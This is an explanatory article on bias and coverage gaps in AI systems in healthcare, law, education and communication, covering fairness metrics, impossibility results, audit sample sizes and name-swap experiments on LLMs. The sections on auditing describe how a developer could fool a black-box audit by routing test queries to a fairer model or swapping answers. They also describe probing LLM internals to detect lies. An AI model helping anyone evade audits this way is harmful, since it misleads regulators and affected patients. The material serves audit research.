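# Bias and coverage gaps in AI used in medicine, law, education and communication: how they are found and who must fix them

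## What bias and coverage gaps are, and how they are measured

Hospitals, courts, schools and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to rank patients by urgency, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, mark essays, transcribe speech and translate. These systems can work well for most people but badly for some. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves different groups, when the task does not justify that difference. A coverage gap is a group, language, dialect, condition or place that nobody built or tested the system for, so the system fails there or its performance is unknown.

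The words "that the task does not justify" are an important part of the definition. A tool that picks more 70-year-olds than 20-year-olds for heart checks is not biased for that reason alone, because heart disease is more common at 70. Some papers leave this condition out. *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) counts a system as biased if any widely accepted fairness measure shows a difference between groups. This rule is easy to apply, but it counts nearly every system as biased, because results for two groups are almost never exactly equal on every measure, so someone still has to decide which differences matter.

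### Examples from medicine, law, education and communication

In medicine, a widely used American care score was biased because it underestimated the needs of Black patients compared with equally ill white patients, as Ahmad and colleagues recount. A triage model, which ranks arriving patients by urgency, would have a coverage gap if its makers had trained and tested it only on adults and a hospital then used it on children.

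The best-known example from law is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. If the makers of a legal-advice chatbot checked its answers only against English law, it would have a coverage gap for a tenant in Scotland, where housing law is different.

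An essay grader is biased if it gives the same essay a lower mark when the name at the top suggests a different ethnicity. A tool that writes feedback on homework may have a coverage gap for pupils still learning the language of instruction if nobody tested it on their writing.

Communication tools can have both problems. Translation tools may favour male roles, according to *AI Insights*, UK government guidance on language models updated in March 2026. A moderation filter would be biased if it removed harmless posts more often in one dialect than in another. A chatbot whose developer ran every safety test in English has a coverage gap in Swahili, even if it behaves well in Swahili, because nobody has tested its safety in that language.

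Speech recognition shows how a coverage gap can lead to bias. In a 2020 study across five US metropolitan areas, summarised by Ahmad and colleagues, commercial systems made roughly twice as many word errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. If the cause is a shortage of recordings of how Black speakers talk, the coverage gap has produced the bias. Ahmad and colleagues also warn against applying the figure to Black speakers in other countries, where accent, dialect or income may be what matters.

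### Where the failures come from

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses a made-up example to show why "biased data", a common explanation for these problems, is too vague. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a model that rates job candidates and marks women down. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes. More data helped the detector because it had lacked examples of women. The hiring model had learned from ratings that people gave past candidates, and those ratings were unfair to women, so every new record repeated the fault.

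The colleague's problem is a bad proxy. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Developers train models on what they can count, which is often not what they want to know. Suresh and Guttag give the examples of using arrests to measure crime and prescriptions of pain medication to measure pain. If police patrol one district twice as heavily as another, residents of the first will be arrested more often for the same offences, and a model that predicts arrests very accurately will rate them as more dangerous than they are. The care score had a similar fault because it used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care.

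Engineers have to deal with gaps in training data. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures widely used to train image classifiers, took about 45% of its images from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a classifier trained on it did worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe. Even a perfectly representative sample holds few examples of a group that makes up 5% of the population, so the model learns less about that group than about the rest.

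The gap is also easy to miss, because the test data usually underrepresents the same groups as the training data. If a system is right 95% of the time for the majority and 60% of the time for a group that makes up 5% of the test data, its average accuracy is about 93%, which looks fine.

Large language models (LLMs) learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. For them, the most important source of bias is the associations between words in the text they learn from, including those between kinds of people and kinds of work. *AI Insights* mentions doctors being assumed to be male and nurses female. Turkish, for instance, has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a system that translates a Turkish sentence about a doctor into English has to choose one, and the text it learned from makes "he" more likely. *AI Insights* also mentions that a model may treat identical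 text differently depending on the race it attributes to the writer.

Accurate data can cause this problem too. Suresh and Guttag note that in 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women depends on what the search is for, and better data will not settle that. The UK guidance calls bias in LLMs fundamentally unavoidable but also lists several ways to reduce it, so the claim is best read as meaning that models start out biased.

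Finally, a sound system can fail because someone uses it in a setting it was not built for. Patient records from Boston may not represent patients in Indianapolis, or even patients in Boston thirty years later. A system may also be used for a different task. For instance, a judge may treat a risk score meant for deciding who needs supervision as a guide to the length of a sentence, which the developers never expected and their tests did not cover.

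### Who is involved, and what an auditor can inspect

The developer is the organisation that builds a model or system (called the "provider" in the European Union's AI Act). The deployer is the organisation that uses it on people, such as a hospital, court, school or platform. One organisation can be both. The distinction matters because the developer knows how the system was built, while the deployer knows who its patients or pupils are and what happened to them afterwards.

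An audit tests a system against a stated standard in order to hold someone to account. It is internal if the developer or deployer runs it and external if an outsider does. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders have little trust in internal audits, partly because organisations seldom publish the results. Under New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, which covers software for hiring and promotion, auditors are not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a direct financial interest in either.

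Regulators are public bodies that enforce the rules. They may inspect systems themselves or rely on others to do so. In the EU, member states designate independent organisations, called "notified bodies", to check whether certain high-risk systems comply with the AI Act.

How much any of these people can learn depends on what they are allowed to see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of access, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sets out who typically has which. The table combines the two. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the values it computes while producing an answer.

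| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs, reads outputs | Test sets, matched inputs, manual attempts to provoke failures | Outside researchers, civil society, users |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as output probabilities or some activations | A better-aimed search for failures | Trusted third-party auditors, some regulators |
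| White-box | All weights and activations, and the ability to retrain | Study of the mechanism behind an output | Internal teams, some regulators |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a design decision | Internal teams; others in part |

Outside-the-box access is separate from other kinds of access, so an auditor may have all of a model's weights and still not know which hospitals supplied its training records.

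Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit, since it lets auditors observe the actual system and query it repeatedly with inputs they choose. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but think they are far from sufficient. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test in advance can change the answers to the test cases without fixing the flaw. An auditor who sees only the outputs also cannot tell whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter placed after it.

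In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that give a yes-or-no answer) on artificial data, then trained other programs to audit them by estimating the difference between two groups' average predictions. With a large enough auditor program, raising the number of queries from 4 towards 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. Giving the auditor access to the classifier's internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the outputs already contain the information needed to calculate the difference between their averages.

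In a changed version of the task, the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the classifier's response to a different input, and the auditor had to spot the false answers. With only yes-or-no outputs, the auditor did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Only access to the classifier's raw scores and internal layers helped. The classifiers took just five inputs each, so the numbers will not transfer to a hospital system. I still expect the same pattern there, with queries being enough to measure a gap in outputs if the developer is honest, but not enough to establish that the developer is honest.

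*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that evaluators outside the leading AI companies seldom, if ever, receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation for the most advanced general-purpose models. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, but they may never see the failures that users run into every day. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that no single party has a complete view.

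### The measures, worked through on one invented tool

A hospital might run a tool that flags patients for extra care on 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, and later learn who needed the care.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need care, flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Need care, not flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Do not need care, flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Do not need care, not flagged | 400 | 700 |
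| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all people who get a flag | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 250 / 1,000 = 25% |
| True positive rate | Share of those needing care who get a flag | 400 / 500 = 80% | 200 / 250 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of those not needing care who get a flag | 100 / 500 = 20% | 50 / 750 = 6.7% |
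| Predictive value | Share of those with a flag who need care | 400 / 500 = 80% | 200 / 250 = 80% |

Two common measures compare selection rates. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' average predictions or selection rates, here 50% minus 25%, or 25 percentage points. The impact ratio, which New York City uses in its hiring rule, is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, here 25 / 50 = 0.5. The two can give very different impressions. If a scholarship goes to 2% of one group and 1% of another, the gap is a single percentage point, while the impact ratio is again 0.5.

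The four-fifths rule, from 1978 US hiring guidelines, sets a threshold for the impact ratio. Under the guidelines, as published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. The invented tool's ratio of 0.5 would be well below this threshold if the rule applied to medicine.

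Computer scientists often reduce the rule to its 0.8 threshold, as *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) does in its formula, but the official text allows exceptions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. For example, if an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring two more women would make the rates equal. A ratio above 0.8 may still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

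The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the agency's decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The statute against job discrimination would not change, and the arithmetic would still be useful even if the rule were withdrawn.

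Whether the invented tool is biased depends on the measure. It satisfies equality of opportunity because its true positive rates match across groups, and predictive parity because its predictive values match. It fails demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, because its selection rates differ. It also fails equalised odds because its false positive rates differ. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that equalised odds requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal.

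For a care tool, the difference in selection rates seems justified, provided that the hospital has measured need correctly, because twice as many people need care in group A as in group B. If the hospital flagged half of group B, it would flag 500 people, of whom at most 250 need care.

The false positive rates are harder to judge because their significance depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a flag leads to a nurse's visit, the healthy people flagged in group A get attention they did not need. If the tool instead predicts reoffending, with the same numbers, and a flag means jail before trial, people in group A who would not have reoffended are jailed three times as often as their counterparts in group B.

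In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica pointed to unequal false positive rates, and the developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Vadlamani and colleagues describe an analysis with the auditing tool AVOIR that supported both claims, each under its own definition of fairness. Better statistics could not have settled the dispute, and mathematicians have since proved that such conflicts are unavoidable for imperfect tools when the groups' underlying rates differ.

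All the measures except the selection rate also depend on knowing who really needed care, so a bad proxy for need can distort the audit in the same way that it distorts the model. Suppose another 250 people in group B were ill but never saw a doctor, so the hospital's records list them as healthy. Then 500 people in group B needed care, and the tool flagged at most 250 of them. Its true positive rate for the group is at most 50%, although the rate calculated from the records is 80%.

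### What researchers can find with each kind of study

In a matched-input test, a researcher gives a system two inputs that are identical except for a sign of identity, such as a name, and compares the outputs. The test needs only black-box access. Over enough pairs, a consistent difference must come from the sign, so the test gives the cleanest evidence of cause. But it misses bad proxies. A care score based on past spending may well be the same for two copies of a patient's record, one marked Black and one marked white, because both copies list the same spending, which is where the unfairness lies.

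An outcome audit compares a system's real decisions with what later happened to the people affected, group by group. Researchers can catch a bad proxy this way if they have a better measure of need to compare it with. They need the deployer's records, which access to the model does not provide. They also have to account for the decision's effect on the outcome. For example, a patient who is flagged, receives care and stays well can later look like a false alarm.

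The main way to measure coverage gaps is the disaggregated test, which reports accuracy for each group separately instead of as one average. If a tool is right for 80% of group A and 90% of group B, the average of 85% hides the difference. The test requires examples with known correct answers from every group, and collecting them can be most of the work for a language with few recordings. The test also does not measure what a doctor or teacher does with the system's output.

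Mathematical proofs apply to every possible tool, even those nobody has built, but a hospital cannot learn from them how its own tool behaves. Researchers can also test an audit by changing the wording, model version or site and repeating it to see whether the result holds. Records of past audits and repairs are the only direct evidence of what organisations catch and fix in practice, though they include only what somebody chose or was required to record.

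## What mathematics shows about fairness measures and audits

### Why the measures conflict

The hospital's hypothetical tool wrongly flags 20% of the healthy people in group A but only 6.7% of those in group B, although its true positive rates and predictive values are the same for both groups. Because of how the three measures are defined, no redesign could remove that difference and keep the other two measures equal unless it made the tool perfectly accurate.

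Let p be the share of a group who need care and PPV the predictive value. The tool correctly flags a share of the group equal to p times the true positive rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so a predictive value of 80% means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of the group who do not need care, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

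False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × true positive rate

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to study tools that predict reoffending. The equation gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 6.7%, for group B. Only the first term differs, because half of group A needs care, compared with a quarter of group B.

The hospital can equalise the false positive rates if it gives up one of the other matches.

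| What the hospital does | False positive rate, A / B | True positive rate, A / B | Predictive value, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the tool alone | 20% / 6.7% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| Raises B's false positive rate | 20% / 20% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 57% |
| Lowers A's false positive rate | 6.7% / 6.7% | 27% / 80% | 80% / 80% |

Raising group B's false positive rate to 20% means flagging another 100 healthy people. Group B then has 350 flags, of which 200 are correct, so its predictive value drops to about 57%. Lowering group A's rate to match group B's original rate, while keeping its predictive value at 80%, leaves only 133 correct flags for the 500 people in group A who need care.

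Many tools give a probability instead of a flag. For these tools, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) define three fairness conditions in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% need care. The average score of people who need care must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do not.

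In their proof, x is the average score of healthy people and y is the average score of ill people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to the share of the group who need care, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 in group A and 0.75x + 0.25y = 0.25 in group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the tool predicts perfectly. If the same share of both groups needed care, the two equations would be identical and many other values would fit.

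Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when an illness is more common in one group than in another. A group's selection rate is p times its true positive rate plus (1 − p) times its false positive rate, where p is the share of the group that is ill. If both error rates match across two such groups, their selection rates can match only if the tool flags ill and healthy people at the same rate, which makes it useless for telling them apart.

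Handing the decision back to doctors or judges does not avoid the conflict, because the result also applies to human estimates of risk, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) cites researchers who, in the 1960s and 1970s, found similar conflicts between definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests.

### What the theorems leave open

The harm an institution wants to avoid gives it a reason to choose one measure over another. Suppose a court adds ten months to the sentence of everyone flagged as high risk, using a tool with the same numbers as the hospital's. People in group A who would not have reoffended serve two extra months on average, and those in group B serve 0.7. Chouldechova proved that this difference always equals the added penalty times the gap in false positive rates. A court that worries about punishing people needlessly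 therefore has a reason to watch that gap, while true positive rates matter more to a hospital that worries about missing ill patients. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and thinks that letting predictive values differ may sometimes be the best compromise.

Kleinberg and colleagues, however, give a good argument for calibration. If a score of 7 means a 50% risk in one group and a 60% risk in another, a judge who knows this has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

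Some gaps between groups are also avoidable. A second care tool might work as well as the first for group A but correctly flag only 150 of the 250 people in group B who need care, and wrongly flag 100 who do not. Group B's true positive rate would then be 60%, its predictive value 60% and its false positive rate 13%. All three are worse than with the first tool, and no theorem requires them to be. A developer who answers a complaint by citing the impossibility theorem should therefore have to show that no available tool does better for the group concerned.

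The share p may also be wrong, because courts record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. The equation still holds for the recorded figures, but if police catch offenders in one group more often than another, the "unavoidable" gap it predicts may not exist when measured against people's actual behaviour.

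The value of p can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a model in which people decide whether to comply with a rule partly in response to how the rule classifies them. In that model, equal error rates and equal predictive values can both hold. This may be relevant to tax or parole rules, but not to diagnosing diseases such as cancer, which patients cannot choose whether to have.

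In practice, few people insist that error rates and predictive values be exactly equal across groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) calculated which combinations are possible if each measure may differ by up to five percentage points between groups. They found many when p, the share of a group with the outcome to be predicted, differed by less than about 20 points between groups. They then searched five real datasets for selections of people that met these limits. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where boys and girls had almost the same results, they found one however many pupils they selected. For a German exam, where p was 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, they found none. Their search program knew the outcomes in advance, so its successes show that a fair selection existed, but building a model to find one without that knowledge is harder.

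A tolerance in percentage points can also hide a large relative difference between groups. If the hospital flagged only the patients it was surest about, 90% of flags might be correct in both groups, and 40% of ill people might get one. The false positive rates would then be 4.4% and 1.5%, a gap well within five points, but a healthy person in group A would be three times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. The hospital would also miss 60% of the people who need care.

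Smola and Smola proved that if two groups' data differ at all, a tool can satisfy any finite list of fairness measures and still fail some other one. Their proof treats each measure as a comparison of two averages, and two populations can agree on any finite number of chosen averages without being identical. I would not read too much into this, because "unfair" here covers any difference between the groups, including those that the task justifies. Still, a regulator cannot certify a tool as free of bias by adding measures to its checklist. Developers cannot solve the problem by deleting all traces of group membership from the data either. Smola and Smola showed that when the outcome's frequency, p, differs between the groups, removing those traces completely, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything useful for prediction.

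### How many people an audit needs

Even with an agreed measure, an auditor needs enough people to tell a real gap from chance. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test detects a real gap of the stated size 80% of the time, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap. For two rates r and s, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

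7.85 × [r(1 − r) + s(1 − s)] / (r − s)²

For rates of 20% and 25%, the part in square brackets is 0.3475 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so the auditor needs about 1,090 people per group. Because the formula squares the difference, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The last column of the table shows how many people an auditor must draw at random to get enough from a group that makes up 5% of the population.

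| Rates to tell apart | People needed per group | Random sample needed for a 5% group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 5,800 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | 21,800 |
| 20% and 22% | 6,500 | 130,000 |
| 20% and 21% | 25,600 | 512,000 |

Each measure counts only some people. The true positive rate counts only those who need care, so telling a rate of 80% from one of 75% also takes 1,090 such people per group. A quarter of group B needs care, so the audit would need about 4,360 patients from that group. Extra data on the majority helps only a little. Even if the auditor knew the majority's rate exactly, detecting a gap between 20% and 25% would still take 500 to 600 people from the minority.

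Groups shrink quickly when they are defined by several characteristics at once. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 10,000 patients give an average of 250 in each. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, the median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. To detect a gap reliably by the usual standard, an audit comparing two groups of 308 needs the gap to be about 10 percentage points (20% against 30%). If one group has only 30 people, the gap must be more than 20 points, however large the other group is.

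For the smallest groups, no gap is large enough to be statistically significant. Suppose a tool rejects half of all applicants, including all four from one subgroup. Chance alone would produce four rejections out of four about 6% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) makes the same point about subgroups of a few people.

Testing many subgroups also raises the chance of false alarms. An auditor who makes 78 comparisons at the 5% level should expect about four even if the tool is fair. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 78, but telling a rate of 20% from one of 25% then requires about 2,500 people per group instead of 1,090. Intersecting groups can also worsen the conflict between measures. Bell and colleagues note that the largest difference in p between these groups is at least as big as the difference between the broader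 groups they make up.

An audit that finds no significant gap in a small group is weak evidence that no gap exists. In an experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected the same artificial gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a subgroup that is too small to test as "unresolved" and reporting its size and the smallest gap the test could have found. The auditor can then collect more data or pool similar groups, though pooling may hide the difference in question. A hospital could also protect a small group without waiting for statistical proof, which seems reasonable when the possible harm is serious and the group will never be large enough to test.

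### How a developer can cheat

These calculations assume that the auditor gets the same answers as real patients would. A developer who can recognise test queries, perhaps because they come from the auditor's account, can run them through a second, fairer model. The auditor then gets exactly the answers that an honest developer selling the fairer model would give, and so cannot distinguish the two developers by analysing the answers alone, however many queries the auditor sends.

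Black-box audits are therefore better at showing that a gap exists than at ruling one out. If an auditor finds a large gap in a big enough sample, cheating is an unlikely explanation, since developers have little reason to make their tools look worse. But an auditor who finds no gap has to trust that the developer didn't cheat.

Auditors are more likely to catch altered answers if they have a second source to compare them with. To make group B's selection rate look like 50% when it is really 25%, the developer of the care tool would have to change 250 of every 1,000 answers for group B from no to yes. If the auditor then compares the answers for 11 randomly chosen group B patients with the hospital's own records, the chance that all 11 match is only 4%. The check needs records that the developer cannot alter and a model that has not changed since the hospital used it on those patients, but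 it is still far easier than getting access to the model's internals.

### What access, data and computing power are worth

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each of three resources helps an auditor: access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries) and compute (the size of the auditing program). They varied all three, trained auditor programs for each combination and ran each combination 64 times.

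In the first task, the programs estimated the demographic parity gap of the 1,650 simulated classifiers. Goyal and colleagues produced a wide range of gaps by penalising unequal predictions to varying degrees when training some classifiers and rewarding them when training others. Enlarging the auditor program cut its average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Extra queries cut the error by about as much, but seeing the classifiers' internals helped several times less. With 100 queries, a large program could estimate the gap accurately from yes-or-no outputs alone.

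The benefit of a larger program may come partly from the experiment's design. The programs had to learn from examples how to estimate the gap from a batch of answers, whereas a human auditor could subtract one group's average from the other's. With 50 queries per group, however, that simple estimate has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so a program that has learned what such classifiers are usually like can improve on it. Real auditors rarely have a thousand similar models with known gaps to learn from. Each batch also had equal numbers of queries from the two groups, so the experiment did not reproduce the shortage of people that makes small groups hard to audit.

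For the second task, spotting a developer's swapped answers, Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 classifiers. They scored the auditor programs by how often they rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yes-or-no outputs gave a score of 0.5. The model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, the last internal layer by 0.06 and the first layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and still carries traces of which question the model actually answered. Using more than about 100 queries per classifier brought little further improvement, as did using larger auditor programs.

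These figures depend on how carefully the developer cheats. At first, the simulated developer used the most similar input that had the opposite answer. Such inputs tend to be borderline cases, so the model's raw scores were close to zero and the substitution was detectable almost every time. Goyal and colleagues then matched the model's confidence as well, which made detection much harder. They did not test a developer who sends every audit query through a separate, fairer model. In that case the internal layers would match the question, and a program trained to spot mismatches would find none. The auditor would need proof that the model under test is the one in use.

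The third task used four real LLMs with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the auditor programs had to detect whether a reply was a lie. Access mattered most here too, but nearly all the benefit came from the internal layer closest to the output. With access to that layer, 100 example conversations gave a score of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 conversations without it. But the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the programs had not been trained on, even with full access and the most data.

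Auditors should decide what they need to find out before they ask for access. To measure a gap in an honest hospital's tool, they should ask for more queries and more patients from small groups. If they suspect cheating, they should ask for the tool's internals, its logs or both.

### Getting by with fewer queries

Queries to a commercial model cost money, and companies often limit them. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), a method that chooses its queries instead of drawing them at random. It trains two small stand-in models that roughly reproduce the answers received so far, one with the largest gap between groups that those answers allow and one with the smallest. BAFA then queries the real system about the texts on which the two models disagree most, retrains the stand-ins and repeats until their gaps are close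 together.

BAFA was tested on a hate-speech filter deliberately made biased and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from short biographies. The gap measured was the difference between groups in how reliably the system ranked correct cases above incorrect ones. The table gives the average number of queries BAFA needed to bring the error below each limit, compared with stratified sampling, which draws at random within each group.

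| System | Error limit | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech filter | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech filter | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold reduction in queries in the first row is the best case, because it comes from a system with a large planted bias and a strict error limit. For GPT-4.1-mini at the looser limit, BAFA cut the number of queries by less than a third, and during the first 100 or so it did worse than random sampling. Its range of possible gaps contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech filter but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which is very different from the small stand-in models. Hartmann and colleagues therefore warn against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases.

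BAFA also needs a lot of computing time in exchange for using fewer queries, because it repeatedly retrains the stand-ins. The auditor still needs a large set of texts whose correct answers and groups are known, about 50,000 in each test. If only 30 of those texts concern a particular group, choosing queries cleverly will not reveal how the system treats the rest of that group. The method also relies on receiving the system's real answers, so a developer who swaps them can deceive the auditor as easily as in any other black-box audit.

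## Experiments that change only the patient's identity

### How a matched-input test works

Economists developed the matched-input test to study employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported answering real job advertisements with made-up résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Employers called back applicants with typically white names much more often than those with typically Black names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and adds that a 2022 study of thousands of US employers confirmed the pattern.

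To test a clinical AI system, a researcher puts the model in the employer's place.

1. Fix the case. The researcher writes a vignette, a short description of a patient's symptoms, history and test results that leaves out who the patient is.
2. Swap the label. Each copy of the vignette gets a different phrase, such as "a low-income Asian man", and a control copy gets none.
3. Repeat. LLMs choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, sent each prompt to three Chinese models 25 times.
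4. Correct for multiple comparisons. The researcher can divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which is called the Bonferroni method, or use the milder Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.
5. Report the flip rate and the average gap. The flip rate is the share of answers that change with the label. The average gap is the net difference between the groups.

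The last step needs both the flip rate and the average gap because either one alone can be misleading. Suppose a label changes 20 of 100 decisions about hospital admission, ten from yes to no and ten from no to yes. The flip rate is 20% and the average gap is zero, so the model is unreliable but neither group does better overall. If the label instead changes five decisions, all from yes to no, the flip rate is only 5%, but every change disadvantages the same group. Liu and colleagues found something close to the first pattern. Changing the patient's identity changed the ranking of the experts' preferred diagnosis in 11 of 19 cases, but apart from an advantage for insured patients, the changes did not consistently favour any group.

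A consistent gap can be attributed to the identity label only if the rest of the text is identical. Yashwant and colleagues warn that a language model asked to write both versions may change the applicant's qualifications along with the identity. They also recommend using one family of models to write the cases and another to judge them, because a model may favour its own style.

### Nine models in the emergency department

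The best-known medical experiment of this kind appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the researchers gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected over 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models also recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as clinically indicated.

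*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), which reports an earlier run with 500 cases and 432,000 answers, shows how much the effect depends on the question. It measured how far each group's average answer was from the unlabelled control's, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

| Question to the model | Average distance from the control, lowest to highest model |
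|---|---|
| How urgent is the case? | 0.7% to 2.3% |
| What further tests does the patient need? | 0.3% to 1.2% |
| Should the patient go home, stay for observation or be admitted? | 1.0% to 2.4% |
| Does the patient need a mental health assessment? | 2.2% to 25.0% |

This measure ignores direction, so chance alone would push it above zero, and the first three rows may be largely noise. For the urgency question, 23 labels and nine models make 207 comparisons, of which about ten should fall below the 5% threshold by chance. Only two models showed significant differences. One, Llama 3.1 70B, rated Black patients as slightly more urgent, with a p-value of 0.035 (the probability of a gap at least that large if the label made no difference). That result would not remain significant after correction for 207 tests. The mental health differences are much too large to dismiss as noise, and Tzortzatou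 Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, notes that the published findings remained significant after correction.

Two physicians reviewed the cases in which at least five of the nine models began to recommend a mental health assessment once the patient had a label, and found no clinical reason for the assessment. In one case, a 45-year-old had hurt their back lifting a heavy box. The models changed their answer if the patient was labelled gay, bisexual, non-binary or transgender, but also if the label was heterosexual. "Heterosexual" had the same effect in four of the five examples that Omar and colleagues print. Part of the effect may therefore come from mentioning sexuality at all, which a doctor would seldom do in a note about back pain. That cannot explain all of it, because LGBTQIA+ patients still got more of these recommendations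 than heterosexual patients.

Two later experiments involving several of the same researchers show that the pattern does not reliably carry over to other specialties. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested ten LLMs on 100 stomach and bowel cases. The models again recommended mental health assessments more often for unhoused, low-income and some transgender patients, but the odds were only about 1.4 to 1.6 times those for the control.

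*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found biases in the opposite direction from those in the emergency study. It collected 2.04 million answers from 12 LLMs. The models referred homeless patients for mental health care 7.7 percentage points less often than the control, and Black transgender women 12.2 points less often. They recommended brain scans 4 points more often for low-income patients, whereas the emergency study had found that models recommended more scans for rich patients. A hospital therefore can't assume that a bias found in one department will have the same direction in another.

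### Clear and ambiguous cases

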